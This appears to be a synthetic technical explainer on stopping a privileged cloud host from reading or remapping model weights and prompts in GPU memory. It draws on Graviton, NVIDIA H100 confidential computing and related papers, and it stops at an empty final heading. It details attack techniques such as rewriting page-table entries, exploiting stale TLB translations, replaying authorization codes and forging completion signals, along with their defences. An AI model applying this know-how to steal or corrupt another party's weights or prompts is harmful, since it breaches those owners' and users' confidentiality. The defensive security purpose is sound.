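# Blocking a Privileged Host from Reading or Remapping Accelerator Memory

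## What the host controls, and the four conditions for protecting a page

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for neural network arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), though neural processing units (NPUs) and several other designs do the same work. An accelerator cannot run a model alone. It needs a conventional computer, called the host, to start it, send it programs and data, and collect the results. In security work, "host" means the software that controls this computer, which includes the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines), as well as the people who administer it.

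On a rented machine, the host belongs to a cloud company, the model belongs to a customer, and the prompts come from the customer's users. By default, the host can read both the model and the prompts. Jain, Go and Mahajan observe in *CloakLM* (2026) that for many AI companies, the trained weights, the numbers a model learned in training, are the entire product. A copy costs a competitor almost nothing to run. Confidential computing is designed to remove the host's access while still letting it schedule work and send data to the device.

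### One model load and one prompt

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), a research design for protected execution on GPUs, describes how programs use an unprotected NVIDIA GPU. To load a language model, for example, a server program calls a runtime library, which turns each call into GPU commands. The driver, a privileged part of the operating system, delivers those commands over the PCI Express (PCIe) bus and manages device memory, the memory the GPU computes from. Server GPUs have their own memory, stacked next to the processor in the same package, while the GPUs in phones and most laptops share the CPU's memory.

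The driver first creates a context, which holds the memory, registers and other state that belong to one program and has its own address space. Every context gets at least one command queue, called a channel, and programs can submit work to the GPU only through a channel. The driver also writes the context's page tables into device memory. These tables map each of the context's virtual addresses to a physical address.

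It can do that because of memory-mapped input/output (MMIO). Certain ranges of the CPU's address space map to the GPU instead of ordinary memory, so a plain CPU load or store reads or writes the device. A base address register (BAR) sets the location of each range. According to envytools' reverse-engineered documentation, *PCI BARs and other means of accessing the GPU*, BAR0 contains the control registers for every engine on the card, BAR1 provides access to device memory, and a third range, BAR2 or BAR3 depending on the card, is usually used for the driver's control structures.

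Next the program requests memory for the weights. The driver picks a range of virtual addresses and a set of free physical pages, then records the mapping between them in the page tables. The program reads the weights from disk into a buffer in host memory, and the runtime queues a copy command with a source and a destination address. The runtime then updates the PUT register over MMIO, which triggers the GPU's command processor to fetch the command and pass it to a copy engine. The copy engine translates the addresses and moves the data by direct memory access (DMA), without further CPU involvement.

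A faulty or hostile device could use DMA to overwrite the host's operating system. An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) therefore translates and limits the device's accesses to host memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a version in which the device sends a virtual address across the bus, the IOMMU looks up and returns the physical address, and the device caches the result. This protects the host from the device but does not protect device memory from the host.

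According to Jain and colleagues, serving software loads the weights into large contiguous regions of device memory once at start-up and never modifies them, and every pass of the model reads them from there in plaintext. Anyone who can read device memory can therefore read the weights at any time while the service is running.

A prompt follows the same path. Its tokens are stored as numbers in host memory until a copy engine fetches them. A launch command gives the command processor the address of the GPU program (a "kernel", unrelated to an operating system kernel), its entry point, the number of threads and the parameters. The compute engine produces activations, the network's intermediate values, and the answer returns through host memory. During training, the device also holds gradients, which are used to correct the weights.

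### Page tables, and what an entry contains

A program on the GPU uses virtual addresses, which the GPU's memory management unit translates into physical ones by walking down a tree of tables. NVIDIA's *Pascal MMU Format Changes* describes a five-level tree for 49-bit addresses. The top 2 bits of an address select one of 4 entries in the root table. The next three groups, of 9, 9 and 8 bits, select an entry in each of the next three tables. With 4 KB pages, 9 more bits select an entry in the last table, and the remaining 12 give the byte within the page. A root entry covers 128 TB of addresses, a third-level entry covers 512 MB, and a last-level entry covers one page. A fourth-level entry can also map a 2 MB page directly, skipping the last table.

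The entry that finally names a physical page is the page table entry (PTE), a 64-bit number on these GPUs. Fernandes (2026), in *[PATCH v10 10/21] gpu*, a proposed addition to a Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, gives the bit positions for the Turing, Ampere and Ada generations. Together with NVIDIA's list of aperture codes they come to this, leaving out the bits for caching, compression and atomic operations:

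| Bits | Field | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Valid | The entry is in use |
| 1–2 | Aperture | 0: this GPU's memory; 1: another GPU's memory; 2 or 3: host memory |
| 5 | Privilege | Accesses by ordinary programs fault |
| 6 | Read-only | Writes fault |
| 8–32 | Page number (device memory) | Which physical page the address leads to |
| 8–53 | Page number (host memory) | The same, with room for larger addresses |

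Hopper and later GPUs follow the same principle but use 57-bit addresses and six page-table levels, according to Fernandes (2026), in *[PATCH v1 08/16] gpu*. Their read-only and privilege bits are part of a five-bit "page classification field", and the page number takes 40 bits for every type of memory.

A page table entry has no field that records which context the physical page belongs to. The memory management unit checks each access against the bits in the entry, so it cannot detect that an entry points to another context's data. The privilege and read-only bits restrict programs on the GPU, but not whoever writes the entry. Bit 4 of the older layout is named "encrypted", but NVIDIA, in its Pascal document, instructs programmers to leave it at zero, and the layout for Hopper, the first generation with confidential computing, omits it.

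The driver normally writes the page-table entries. According to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), it allocates the tables, sets the mappings and enforces the separation between processes. The paper also shows that an unprivileged GPU program can corrupt an entry by flipping bits in memory, a separate problem with different remedies. The driver needs to write the first tables before any translation works, and NVIDIA's hardware provides a way to do this. *PRAMIN aperture mechanism*, a page of Linux driver documentation current as of the Ampere generation, describes a 1 MiB window inside BAR0 that the CPU can move across all of device memory without involving the GPU's page tables. Covering the memory of a 40 GB card takes about 40,000 window positions.

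### One changed entry

In this example, two contexts run on the same GPU. Context A serves a model and keeps some of its weights in physical page 700,000. Context B can be any other program the host runs, and it has a scratch buffer in page 120,000. The page numbers are invented.

| Step | What happens | A's entry leads to | B's entry leads to | What B reads at its own address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
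| 1 | The driver maps one page for each context | 700,000 | 120,000 | Its own scratch data |
| 2 | The host overwrites the page number in B's entry | 700,000 | 700,000 | Scratch data, as long as the GPU has the old translation cached |
| 3 | The host flushes the cached translation | 700,000 | 700,000 | A's weights |

A's entry never changes, so A gets no fault and inference continues as before. If the read-only bit in B's entry is clear, B can alter the weights as well as read them.

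The example uses a 4 KB page, but Lin and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver gives ordinary allocations 2 MB pages. Changing one entry then exposes about a million 16-bit weights. A model with 8 billion such weights takes up roughly 7,600 entries, which a program with the driver's privileges can change in a short loop.

The host can also remap the victim's own entry. If it changes the entry's aperture from 0 to 2 and supplies a suitable page number, the victim's next write through that entry goes to host memory, so activations meant for the GPU go to the host instead. If the host points the entry at a page it has filled, the model computes on the host's numbers. Nothing has leaked yet, but the results are worthless, and the user has no way to tell.

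### The other routes to the data

In a GPU's ordinary mode, a host administrator can read the weights directly through the BARs, which is simpler than remapping. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, reports that this mode lets host administrators freely read and change both the GPU's control registers and its device memory through the BARs.

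The host can also have the GPU read the memory for it. A copy engine moves whatever data its commands specify, and those commands are queued in host memory, where the host can edit them or add its own. Volos and colleagues point out that this lets an attacker choose which GPU program runs and with what parameters. Dividing the GPU into virtual devices, one per virtual machine, does not prevent this, because the hypervisor decides which machine gets which device.

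The host could also attack the GPU at a lower level, through its firmware. A modern GPU contains several small processors that manage it, and the host supplies much of their code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* page describes how the driver resets such a processor, loads its firmware by DMA and starts it. If the host could load its own firmware, it could bypass any rule that the firmware was meant to enforce. NVIDIA partly prevents this even on GPUs without confidential computing. *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, in the same documentation, explains that on GPUs up to Ampere, hardware checks a signature on the most trusted code. After a reset, that code verifies firmware before loading it onto other processors. A valid signature shows who issued the firmware, but that version may still have known flaws.

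Finally, the host can wait for a program to end. The program's memory then goes to the next one, along with its contents unless something erases them first. Wang and Oswald (2024) note in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* that CPUs have long handled this better than GPUs. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the leak was in local memory, a small scratchpad that the threads of a GPU program share. An ordinary process on the same GPU, with none of the host's privileges, repeatedly dumped what a chat program had left there. It identified the model from the fragments, then used data from the model's final layer to recover the responses.

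### Why a confidential virtual machine is not enough

Good protection already exists for the CPU. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide confidential virtual machines (CVMs), which keep their memory secret from the hypervisor that runs them. An encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts everything a CVM writes to its private memory with a temporary key unique to that CVM, so an administrator who dumps that memory gets ciphertext. The CVM can also prove to a remote user that it is genuine through attestation, in which the hardware signs a report identifying itself and its settings. But the protection covers only the CPU and the CVM's private memory. Devices may not access that memory, so the CVM encrypts outgoing data in software and places it in an unprotected shared area, the bounce buffer, from which the device collects it. Gu and colleagues explain why this works for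 a disk or a network card but not for a GPU. A disk can store ciphertext, but a GPU has to calculate with the data, so the data must be in device memory in plaintext, across a bus that the host controls and behind BARs that the host can read.

The device needs its own trusted execution environment (TEE), which privileged software outside it cannot read or alter. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE on the CPU. The CPU and device TEEs have to work together, which enlarges the trusted computing base (TCB), all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. A CVM that uses a protected GPU also has the privileges to configure it, so an attacker who breaks into the CVM gains control of the GPU too.

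### Four conditions

Volos and colleagues reduced the problem to a single physical page. Suppose the page holds sensitive data and belongs to a context whose user shares a secret key with the GPU. Four conditions, which they call invariants, together amount to isolation:

1. Nobody can map the page into a context other than its own.
2. Nobody can unmap the page without authorization from the user who holds the key.
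3. Untrusted software on the host cannot reach the page over MMIO.
4. The device clears the page before anyone maps it into another context.

In this definition, "sensitive data" includes the protected program's code and data, and also the page tables, page directories and channel descriptors of every channel on the device, even channels the program does not own. Without these structures, the conditions would not protect the weight page, because a host that could not read the page through a BAR could still write through the same BAR to a table that maps it, and carry out the three steps above.

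The four conditions include consent for unmapping because, besides removing access, unmapping frees the physical page for the host to reassign and leaves a gap in the victim's address space. The host could fill that gap with a page it can read, and the victim's program would unknowingly keep writing to the same virtual address.

These conditions can be used to test any scheme meant to keep a host out of device memory, whether hardware on the device enforces them, as in Graviton, or a layer of trusted software does. They are not sufficient, because a forged copy command in the victim's own channel can move weights from a protected page to an unprotected one without changing any mapping. The unprotected page could be one that the context also uses, such as a page for synchronizing with the driver. The device must therefore also reject commands that did not come from the user. All four conditions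 also assume genuine firmware, which the user can only establish by attestation.

### The adversary, and what designs leave out

Published designs assume a strong attacker. In Gu and colleagues' threat model for NVIDIA's system, the attacker can control the boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and peripheral devices, and can read and alter traffic between the CPU and GPU. The attacker can also flash new firmware onto the GPU, move the GPU from one CVM to another, or remove it from the machine. Volos and colleagues likewise consider an attacker in the server room who probes the PCIe bus.

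Jain and colleagues protect weights by scattering them across physical pages, which makes a raw memory dump hard to reassemble. They trust the host's operating system and drivers, and they concede that an attacker who can read the mappings defeats any such scheme. A privileged host can read the mappings on an unprotected GPU, so scattering does not protect the weights from it.

The security guarantee usually excludes three kinds of attack. One is denial of service, which the device cannot prevent because the design deliberately leaves scheduling and power under the host's control, so the device cannot force the host to keep a program running. Some apparent loopholes therefore don't break the guarantee, because they only allow denial of service. In Graviton, for example, untrusted host software sets the size of the protected memory region. If it makes the region too small, the user's program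 cannot start, but no data leaks.

Most side channels are also out of scope, because nobody has an efficient general defence. A side channel reveals information through timing, access patterns or power use instead of through the data itself. Volos and colleagues called efficient countermeasures an open problem in 2018, and *PAGE404* suggests that the difficulty persists. The paper studies NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module and automatically moves frequently used pages from host memory to device memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that tenants in separate hardware partitions of the GPU share the counters and driver code that trigger these moves. By timing its own page moves, an unprivileged tenant could tell which language model a neighbour was running with around 90% accuracy or better, and could estimate the number of tokens processed with an average error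 of about 4.6.

NVIDIA replied that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share its NVLink interconnect. The researchers answered that the attack does not need a shared interconnect. NVIDIA is right that the attack recovers neither weights nor prompt text, but a model's identity and the length of its inputs can be worth hiding too. A host that runs the driver itself receives the page-move notifications directly, so it does not need to infer them from timing.

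The last exclusion is probing inside the chip package. Volos and colleagues chose to trust the package because encrypting device memory and checking its integrity would use capacity and bandwidth that accelerators can hardly spare. In server GPUs, the memory stacks connect to the processor through a slice of silicon within the package. This connection is extremely hard to tap, and Gu and colleagues add that opening the package is likely to destroy the chip. An attacker who succeeded anyway would find the weights in plaintext. The reasoning holds only for memory inside the package. Many workstation cards carry their memory chips on the circuit board, connected to the processor by copper traces. Volos and colleagues describe similar traces between a CPU and its memory as easy to snoop on and tamper with.

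## Closing the host's direct access to device memory and registers

The third of the four conditions, that host software cannot reach a sensitive page over MMIO, is the easiest to enforce. Every MMIO access enters the device through its PCIe controller, so a check there can stop all of them without changes to the rest of the chip. This condition also has to be enforced first, because a host that can still write to the page tables through a BAR can get around the other three.

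### Range checks

For Graviton, Volos and colleagues proposed checking the host's accesses by address. At start-up, device memory is split into regions with known boundaries. When a read or write arrives from the bus, the bus controller compares its device-memory address with those boundaries and passes it on only if the host may use that region. Volos and colleagues wanted to leave the GPU's cores, memory management unit and memory controller unchanged because accelerators are very sensitive to delays in address translation, and a check on every translation would leave much of the hardware idle.

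The filter has to check the location in device memory, not the address the CPU issued. The movable window in BAR0 keeps the same bus addresses wherever in device memory it points, so a filter that checked only those addresses could not distinguish protected pages from open ones.

The boundaries of the protected region must also stay fixed. In Graviton, the host sets them only during initialization. If the host could shrink the region while a program was running, some of the program's pages would fall outside it and become readable.

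### Graviton's regions and NVIDIA's

Graviton divides GPU memory into three regions. The host can read and write the unprotected region, where the driver keeps the buffers it shares with the device for synchronization and interrupts. The protected region holds programs and their data. The driver can still choose which of these pages to allocate, but only the GPU's engines can read or write them. Only the command processor can access the hidden region, where it stores each channel's encryption key and a record of who owns each page. Volos and colleagues calculated that the ownership record for a 6 GB card would take 12 MB, about 0.2% of its memory. They emulated Graviton's new commands in software on ordinary NVIDIA cards, so their experiments did not test whether a hardware filter would stop an attacker.

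NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU, divides its memory in a similar way. NVIDIA's *Confidential computing using parallel processors with code and data protection* (2023), a patent application, describes a Compute Protected Region (CPR) for the user's programs and data, an access controlled region for trusted firmware, and an unprotected remainder. In one example the protected region takes 95% of the memory, which on an 80 GB H100 would leave 4 GB for encrypted commands and transfer buffers. The application lists the routes that firewalls on the GPU would close: BAR1, BAR2, the movable window, direct links to other chips, and NVLink, which connects GPUs to each other.

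A patent application describes possible designs, and the product may differ. But Gu and colleagues traced NVIDIA's driver on an H100 and found that BAR2 no longer reaches the CPR once protection is on. This restriction applies to the trusted driver inside the CVM as well as to the host, so the driver has to send encrypted requests to a processor on the GPU instead.

NVIDIA's design also restricts access in the other direction: once a compute engine has accessed the CPR, any attempt it makes to access memory outside the CPR causes a fault. Copy engines are exempt from this rule, but they encrypt any data they move out of the CPR. Graviton lets a protected program map unprotected pages too, so a bug in the program could write secrets where the host can read them, while the same bug on the H100 would cause a fault.

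### Why some registers stay open

The BARs expose registers as well as memory. Through these registers, the CPU can switch the GPU's engines on and off and tell the command processor where to find a channel's descriptor. A host with full access to them could interfere with a program without reading its memory. In confidential mode, the H100 therefore activates a second filter, the BAR0 decoupler, which blocks access to most registers.

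Some registers must stay open to the host, because it still has to identify the card, monitor its temperature, control its power, update its firmware and reset it between customers. Each open register carries some risk. Reading one may reveal something about the user's program if the register's value depends on what the program is doing. Writing to one may affect more than the designers intended, especially if the register also controls a debugging function or a memory boundary.

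Gu and colleagues found a mild example of the first kind. When a program on the GPU makes an invalid memory access, the GPU records a fault. In confidential mode, it keeps this record in the CPR and sends the driver an encrypted copy through shared memory. The driver must track how far the GPU has written, so NVIDIA reused some BAR0 registers to hold that position. The host can also read these registers, so it can detect when a fault occurs but not what the fault was. Gu and colleagues rate the risk as low because faults are rare.

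### The register scan

To measure how much the decoupler hides, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that acts as a hostile host. It read all 16 MB of an H100's BAR0 4 bytes at a time (4,194,304 reads), once with confidential mode off and once with it on. The paper does not give the share of zeros with confidential mode off, so the figure below for that share is the remainder.

| Result of the read | Protection off | Protection on |
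|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a non-zero value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, so the decoupler clearly removes most of what a host could read before. The scan does not support the stronger claim, in Gu and colleagues' conference slides, that the decoupler hides 99.78% of control registers. Four fifths of the fields returned errors even with protection off, and many of those addresses may never have held a readable register. A zero is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the decoupler blocked the read, that nothing exists at that address, or that the register contains zero. The paper notes that an attacker faces the same ambiguity.

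The scan does not show what the 1,042 exposed fields do. NVIDIA does not publish the specifications of its control registers, and only a few appear in its open-source code. The fields could all hold harmless data, such as version numbers and temperatures, or a few could reveal something about the user's work. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain what the fields are for and why they need to stay open.

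The program also only read registers. A register that returns zero might still accept a write, and writes are more dangerous than reads. A single pass over BAR0 also can't show whether a value changes while a model runs.

The result gives a little evidence about memory. If the H100 still has the movable window at its old size of 1 MiB, 262,144 of the reads fell within it. Only 1,042 reads in all of BAR0 returned non-zero values, so the window cannot have been exposing a stretch of memory full of weights. It may have been closed or pointed at empty memory.

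### Debug modes, counters, firmware and management controllers

Engineers need to see inside a chip to debug it, and an attacker could use the same access. The H100 has three modes: confidential computing off, on, and a developer mode called CC-DevTools, which lets programmers measure their code's performance. NVIDIA's two descriptions of the developer mode are hard to reconcile. Its post introducing the feature says the mode follows the same workflows as full protection but with "security protections disabled". *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, says that all the encryption stays on and only the performance counters become accessible. Both could be true if the data still travels encrypted while the firewalls are disabled, but neither document confirms this. It is therefore safer to treat the developer mode as unprotected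 and withhold weights and prompts from any GPU that reports it. Graviton similarly includes a debugging flag in the signed report that the user receives when creating a protected channel.

Performance counters are a risk because they record how the hardware behaves while a program runs. They contain no weights or prompts, but even coarse activity data can identify a model, as the page-move attack on Grace Hopper showed. The H100 disables them in full confidential mode. NVIDIA's patent application also covers counters that management hardware could read without using the PCIe bus, so a firewall on that bus would not block those reads. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode also disables JTAG, a standard electrical interface for testing chips.

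The main management hardware is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on a server's motherboard with its own memory and network connection. Technicians use it to control servers remotely, including their power and firmware. It connects to the server's components over a management bus, so the PCIe filter does not cover it. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block every management path to a customer's data and limit the remaining paths to anonymous information about the card's health. Gu and colleagues include the BMC in their threat model, but their scan covered only BAR0, so the evidence for this route is NVIDIA's own account.

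Firmware updates have to stay possible, and the host can start them. Once the firmware has passed its signature check and loaded, the hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset. An old, flawed version can still have a valid signature, so the user also has to check the version through attestation.

The host can switch confidential mode off over PCIe or through the BMC, but the new setting takes effect only after a reset, which erases the memory.

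### Clearing memory at a reset

According to NVIDIA's post, the host first requests a mode and resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware then erases the memory and the rest of the device's state, sets up the firewall, and only then enables the PCIe connection. When the customer leaves, the host triggers another reset and the firmware erases everything again. The reset also destroys the keys that protected the customer's data in transit.

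The sequence protects the data because the firmware finishes erasing it before the bus connection comes up. If the connection came up earlier, a host that had just switched protection off could read whatever remained of the previous customer's weights. A host that never triggers the reset also gains no access, because the old firewall stays in place.

### Clearing pages while a job runs

Programs also free memory long before a reset, so the device has to meet the fourth condition, clearing pages before reuse, while jobs are running. In Graviton, the user's own runtime library runs a small GPU program to overwrite the pages. The library then authorizes the GPU to unmap them, using a message that the host cannot forge.

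A crashed program cannot clean up after itself, so Graviton also lets the driver destroy a channel without the user's authorization. The command processor then unmaps and clears the pages that belonged only to that channel. It also flushes the caches, because its own memory accesses bypass them. A hostile driver could use this command to kill a running program, but it would recover only cleared pages.

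On an ordinary NVIDIA GPU, a copy engine clears freed pages. In confidential mode the job moves to SEC2, a security microcontroller on the GPU that can verify signed commands. Gu and colleagues traced the process:

1. The driver in the CVM splits the memory to be freed into chunks and writes a clearing command for each.
2. It signs the commands with a key that it shares with SEC2 and places them, with their signatures, in unprotected host memory.
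3. SEC2 checks each signature and fills the chunk with zeros.
4. After each chunk, SEC2 updates a semaphore, a memory location that the driver watches. After the last chunk, it also flushes the caches and signals that the whole block is clear.

Gu and colleagues found that the commands on this channel are signed but not encrypted. The host can therefore read them and see when a program frees memory, though it cannot alter them unnoticed. NVIDIA's newer drivers create a separate encryption key for the channel but do not yet use it, so the researchers suspect that encryption may come later.

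The completion signals are the more serious weakness because they have no protection. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, and there are no keys for messages from SEC2 back to the driver. The host can therefore change a semaphore to make unfinished clearing look complete. It might also withhold the command and forge the signal, so that the page is never cleared.

The damage would probably be limited. In Gu and colleagues' set-up, the whole GPU belongs to one CVM, so the next program to receive the uncleared page would run in the same CVM, and the page would still be inside the CPR, where the host cannot reach it. The erasure at a reset does not depend on these signals. Gu and colleagues report that the host can tamper with the signals, but not that they recovered any data this way. The risk is greater when one CVM runs programs for people who do not trust each other, such as a service's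 customers sharing a GPU.

### Signs that the filter has failed

A host that reads device memory leaves no trace in the user's program, so a tester must control both the host and the CVM to find a failure in the protection.

| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| A program in the CVM fills protected memory with a known pattern, and the host searches for it through each BAR | Any part of the pattern appears |
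| The host scans the registers with the GPU idle and again with a model running | More fields return values than before, or values other than the fault position follow the workload |
| The host and the BMC request performance counters in full confidential mode | Either of them receives readings |
| A GPU program that has used protected memory writes outside it | The write succeeds without a fault |
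| The host switches protection off, resets the GPU and reads its memory | Data from the previous session remains |
| A program reads newly allocated memory before writing to it | Another program's data appears |

The first test uses a known pattern, which removes the ambiguity of the register scan. If the host reads only zeros from a page that the tester knows contains the pattern, an empty page cannot be the explanation.

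## Letting hardware on the device approve every mapping change

On an ordinary GPU, the driver writes the page tables. The driver runs on the host, so if a filter on the PCIe connection stops the host from writing page tables, another component has to do it. In Graviton, the 2018 design by Volos and colleagues, that component is the GPU's command processor. The driver still chooses which virtual addresses and physical pages a buffer gets, but it submits that choice to the command processor, which looks up who owns each page and writes the page table only if the request passes a set of checks.

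Volos and colleagues rejected a simpler scheme that would give every channel a fixed share of device memory, because memory would sit idle whenever a program needed less than its share. Fixed shares would also prevent one program's channels from sharing buffers, which CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, requires for streams. Streams let a program copy data and compute at the same time.

### The key behind a protected context

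Graviton ties each protected context to a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's runtime library holds the private key. When the driver opens a channel for that user, the command processor generates a channel key, encrypts it with the user's public key and returns it in a signed statement. The driver delivers the statement but cannot decrypt the channel key, so only the user and the GPU have it. Each can use it to authenticate messages with a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that nobody can compute without the key.

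The private key must be kept where the host cannot reach it. Wang and Oswald write that Graviton does not need a TEE on the CPU, but this is true only if the user's runtime runs somewhere else that the host cannot reach, such as a machine on the user's own premises. For a program in the cloud, Volos and colleagues put the runtime in a CPU TEE and list removing that dependency as future work.

### The ownership table

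The command processor keeps its record of owners in the hidden region of device memory. The record has one entry for each 4 KB physical page, with these fields:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `owner_id` | The channel that owns the page | Shows whether a new mapping would cross into another user's context |
| `state` | Free or mapped | Stops the driver from handing out a page twice |
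| `refcnt` | The number of channels that map the page | Keeps a shared page in place until its last channel lets go |
| `lock` | Locked or unlocked | Marks pages that need the user's consent to unmap |
| `pgd_index` | The page-directory entry leading to the table that maps this page | Lets the command processor work back from a physical page to its virtual address |
| `pgt_entrycnt` | If the page holds a page table, the number of entries in use | Shows whether a locked table is empty and safe to detach |

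This table records the owner of each physical page, which a page table entry does not. Each physical page has one record, so any request to map the page, from any context, leads to the same record.

The owner could also be recorded in the page table entry. *CAMI* (Lan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds an owner field to each entry in a simulated GPU and compares it with the identity of the requesting thread at every translation, with little reported slowdown. But the design is meant to keep threads of one program out of each other's private memory, and its threat model excludes compromised privileged software. The driver writes the owner field, so a hostile driver could put context B's identity in an entry that points to context A's page.

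Volos and colleagues assume 8 bytes per record, which gives the 12 MB mentioned earlier for a 6 GB card. An 80 GB card has 20,971,520 pages of 4 KB, so its table needs 160 MB, the same share of its memory. Larger pages do not shrink the table, because Graviton still tracks ownership in 4 KB units. It adds one bit to show whether a small or a big virtual page covers the unit.

### The commands

Graviton adds five commands that both ordinary and protected channels must use. Otherwise, the host could freely edit an ordinary channel's tables and point them at a protected page.

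`CH_CREATE` opens a channel. The driver supplies a channel number, the address of a page directory (the upper table in a two-level tree) and, for a protected channel, the user's public key. The command processor checks that the directory and the channel's descriptor both lie in the protected region, where the driver cannot edit them later through a BAR, and that their pages are free. It then marks the pages as mapped, records the new channel as their owner and, if the channel is protected, locks them. It also clears the directory, because an attacker could otherwise fill a page with translations beforehand and have the GPU use it as a directory.

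`CH_PDE` attaches a page table to the directory or detaches one. To attach a table, the command processor requires either free pages in the protected region or pages already in use whose owner has the same public key as the requesting channel. The second option lets one user's streams share memory. The command processor clears the table for the same reason it clears a directory. It will not detach a locked table that still contains valid entries. NVIDIA's current GPUs have five or six levels of tables instead of two, so a modern version would have to apply these checks at every level.

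The main command, `CH_PTE`, creates or removes the mappings for a contiguous range of virtual addresses. For a new mapping, each physical page must be free or already belong to a context with the same public key. If the channel is protected, the newly mapped pages become locked. Removing a mapping to a locked page requires a MAC from the user.

`CH_DESTROY` closes a channel and releases its memory. It normally carries a MAC from the user, but the command processor accepts it without one so that the driver can recover memory after a crash.

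`CH_MEASURE` computes a digest of the contents of a range of virtual addresses and protects the result with the channel key. The user needs it at start-up because Graviton has no hardware for decrypting bulk data and instead uses a small GPU program to decrypt whatever the user sends. That program must be sent first, in plaintext, through memory that the host controls. After the copy, the runtime requests a measurement of the program and compares it with a digest that it computed itself. If the two match, the host has not altered the program, and the runtime can start sending encrypted data.

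The driver does not have the channel key, so it cannot send these commands through the channel they configure. Instead, it uses separate bootstrap channels, whose own tables are in unprotected memory. The command processor recognizes a bootstrap channel by that location and prevents it from sending work to the copy or compute engines, which could read protected data. It also prevents a bootstrap channel from configuring another one. Otherwise, the driver might name a victim's data page as a page table for the second channel, and the command processor would overwrite the victim's data with page table entries.

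### Unmapping with the user's consent

After clearing a buffer that the program no longer needs, the runtime computes a MAC over the channel number and the buffer's starting virtual address and size. It gives the MAC to the driver, which attaches it to a `CH_PTE` command. If the buffer spans several page tables, the runtime produces one MAC for each.

A valid MAC could still be dangerous if the host could use it twice. Suppose a program frees a 2 MB buffer and later receives a new buffer at the same virtual address, where it stores weights. The channel number, address and size all match those in the old MAC, so a host that had saved that MAC could resubmit it and unmap the weights. Graviton prevents this by including a counter for each channel in the MAC computation. By the time the host replays the old MAC, the counter has changed and the check fails.

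The host can also withhold a genuine authorization. The pages then stay locked and empty, which costs the host memory and reveals nothing.

### Stale translations

Even when the page table is correct, the GPU may use an old copy of an entry, because the memory management unit caches recent translations in a translation lookaside buffer (TLB). On an ordinary GPU, the driver has to flush the TLB after the page table changes.

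A hostile driver could exploit this by skipping the flush. It would map a free page into context B, an ordinary program under its control, and have B read the page so that the translation entered the cache. It would then unmap the page from B and give it to context A, which would fill it with weights. B could still read the page through the cached translation, even though the ownership table would correctly list A as the only owner and B's page table would no longer map the page.

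In Graviton, the command processor flushes the TLB as part of every `CH_PTE` command that creates a mapping, instead of leaving that decision to the driver. This removes B's old translation before A receives the page.

### The signed summary

The command processor can identify a page's owner but not which buffers are sensitive. A protected channel may also map unprotected pages, so a driver could fill a request for weight storage with pages that the host can read.

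The user's runtime has to detect that itself. After each successful `CH_PTE`, the command processor returns a summary with the channel number, the starting virtual address, the number of pages, how many of them are in the protected region, and a hash of the protected pages' physical addresses. A MAC under the channel key, tied to the channel's counter, prevents the driver from forging a summary or replaying an old one.

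For a 2 MB buffer of 4 KB pages, the total page count and the protected page count should both be 512. If the protected count is 511, the host can read one page, and the runtime must not put weights in the buffer. When a program maps an existing buffer into a second stream, the runtime compares the new hash with the original to confirm that the driver used the same physical pages.

The rule that lets one user's channels share pages seems to leave a gap that Volos and colleagues do not discuss. A driver could assign overlapping pages to two requests from the same user, and the command processor would allow it because the public keys match. The runtime could detect an exact repeat from the hash, but a partial overlap would produce a different hash. No data would leave the context, but writes to one buffer would silently overwrite part of another. A runtime could guard against this by writing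 a different pattern to each new buffer and then reading them all back.

### One attack, step by step

In this version of the earlier remapping example, context A is a protected context that keeps weights in physical page 700,000. The host controls context B and is trying to use it to read that page.

| The host's attempt | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write the page number into B's table through a BAR | B's table is in the protected region | The filter rejects the write |
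| Map the page into B with `CH_PTE` | The page is in use, and B's context does not have A's public key | The command fails |
| Unmap the page from A with `CH_PTE`, without a MAC | The page is locked | The command fails |
| Try again with a MAC from an earlier unmapping | The counter has changed | The command fails |
| Detach A's whole page table with `CH_PDE` | The table is locked and contains valid entries | The command fails |
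| Destroy A's channel with `CH_DESTROY`, without a MAC | The command processor accepts this command from anyone | A stops, and the command processor clears the page |
| Map the page into B with `CH_PTE` | The page is free | The command succeeds, and B reads an empty page |

The host needs the page to be freed while it still contains weights, and no command does that. The runtime clears a page before authorizing the unmapping, and the command processor clears it if the host destroys the channel without authorization. Destroying the channel therefore denies A service, which Graviton does not try to prevent, but gives the host no data. If A has a second channel that shares the page, the reference count drops from two to one, so the page is neither freed nor cleared.

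In the second row, the host can also create another channel with A's public key, which it knows because the driver passed the key to the GPU. The command processor will treat the new channel as part of A's context and let the driver map page 700,000 into it. But it will accept only commands encrypted with A's channel key. The host does not have that key, so it cannot use the channel to reach the weights.

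Data also passes through registers and caches, which the ownership table does not cover. This matters when a GPU interrupts one program to run another. Volos and colleagues propose flushing the registers and caches if the switch happens between blocks of threads, and saving their contents in hidden memory if it happens partway through a block.

### What the emulation measured

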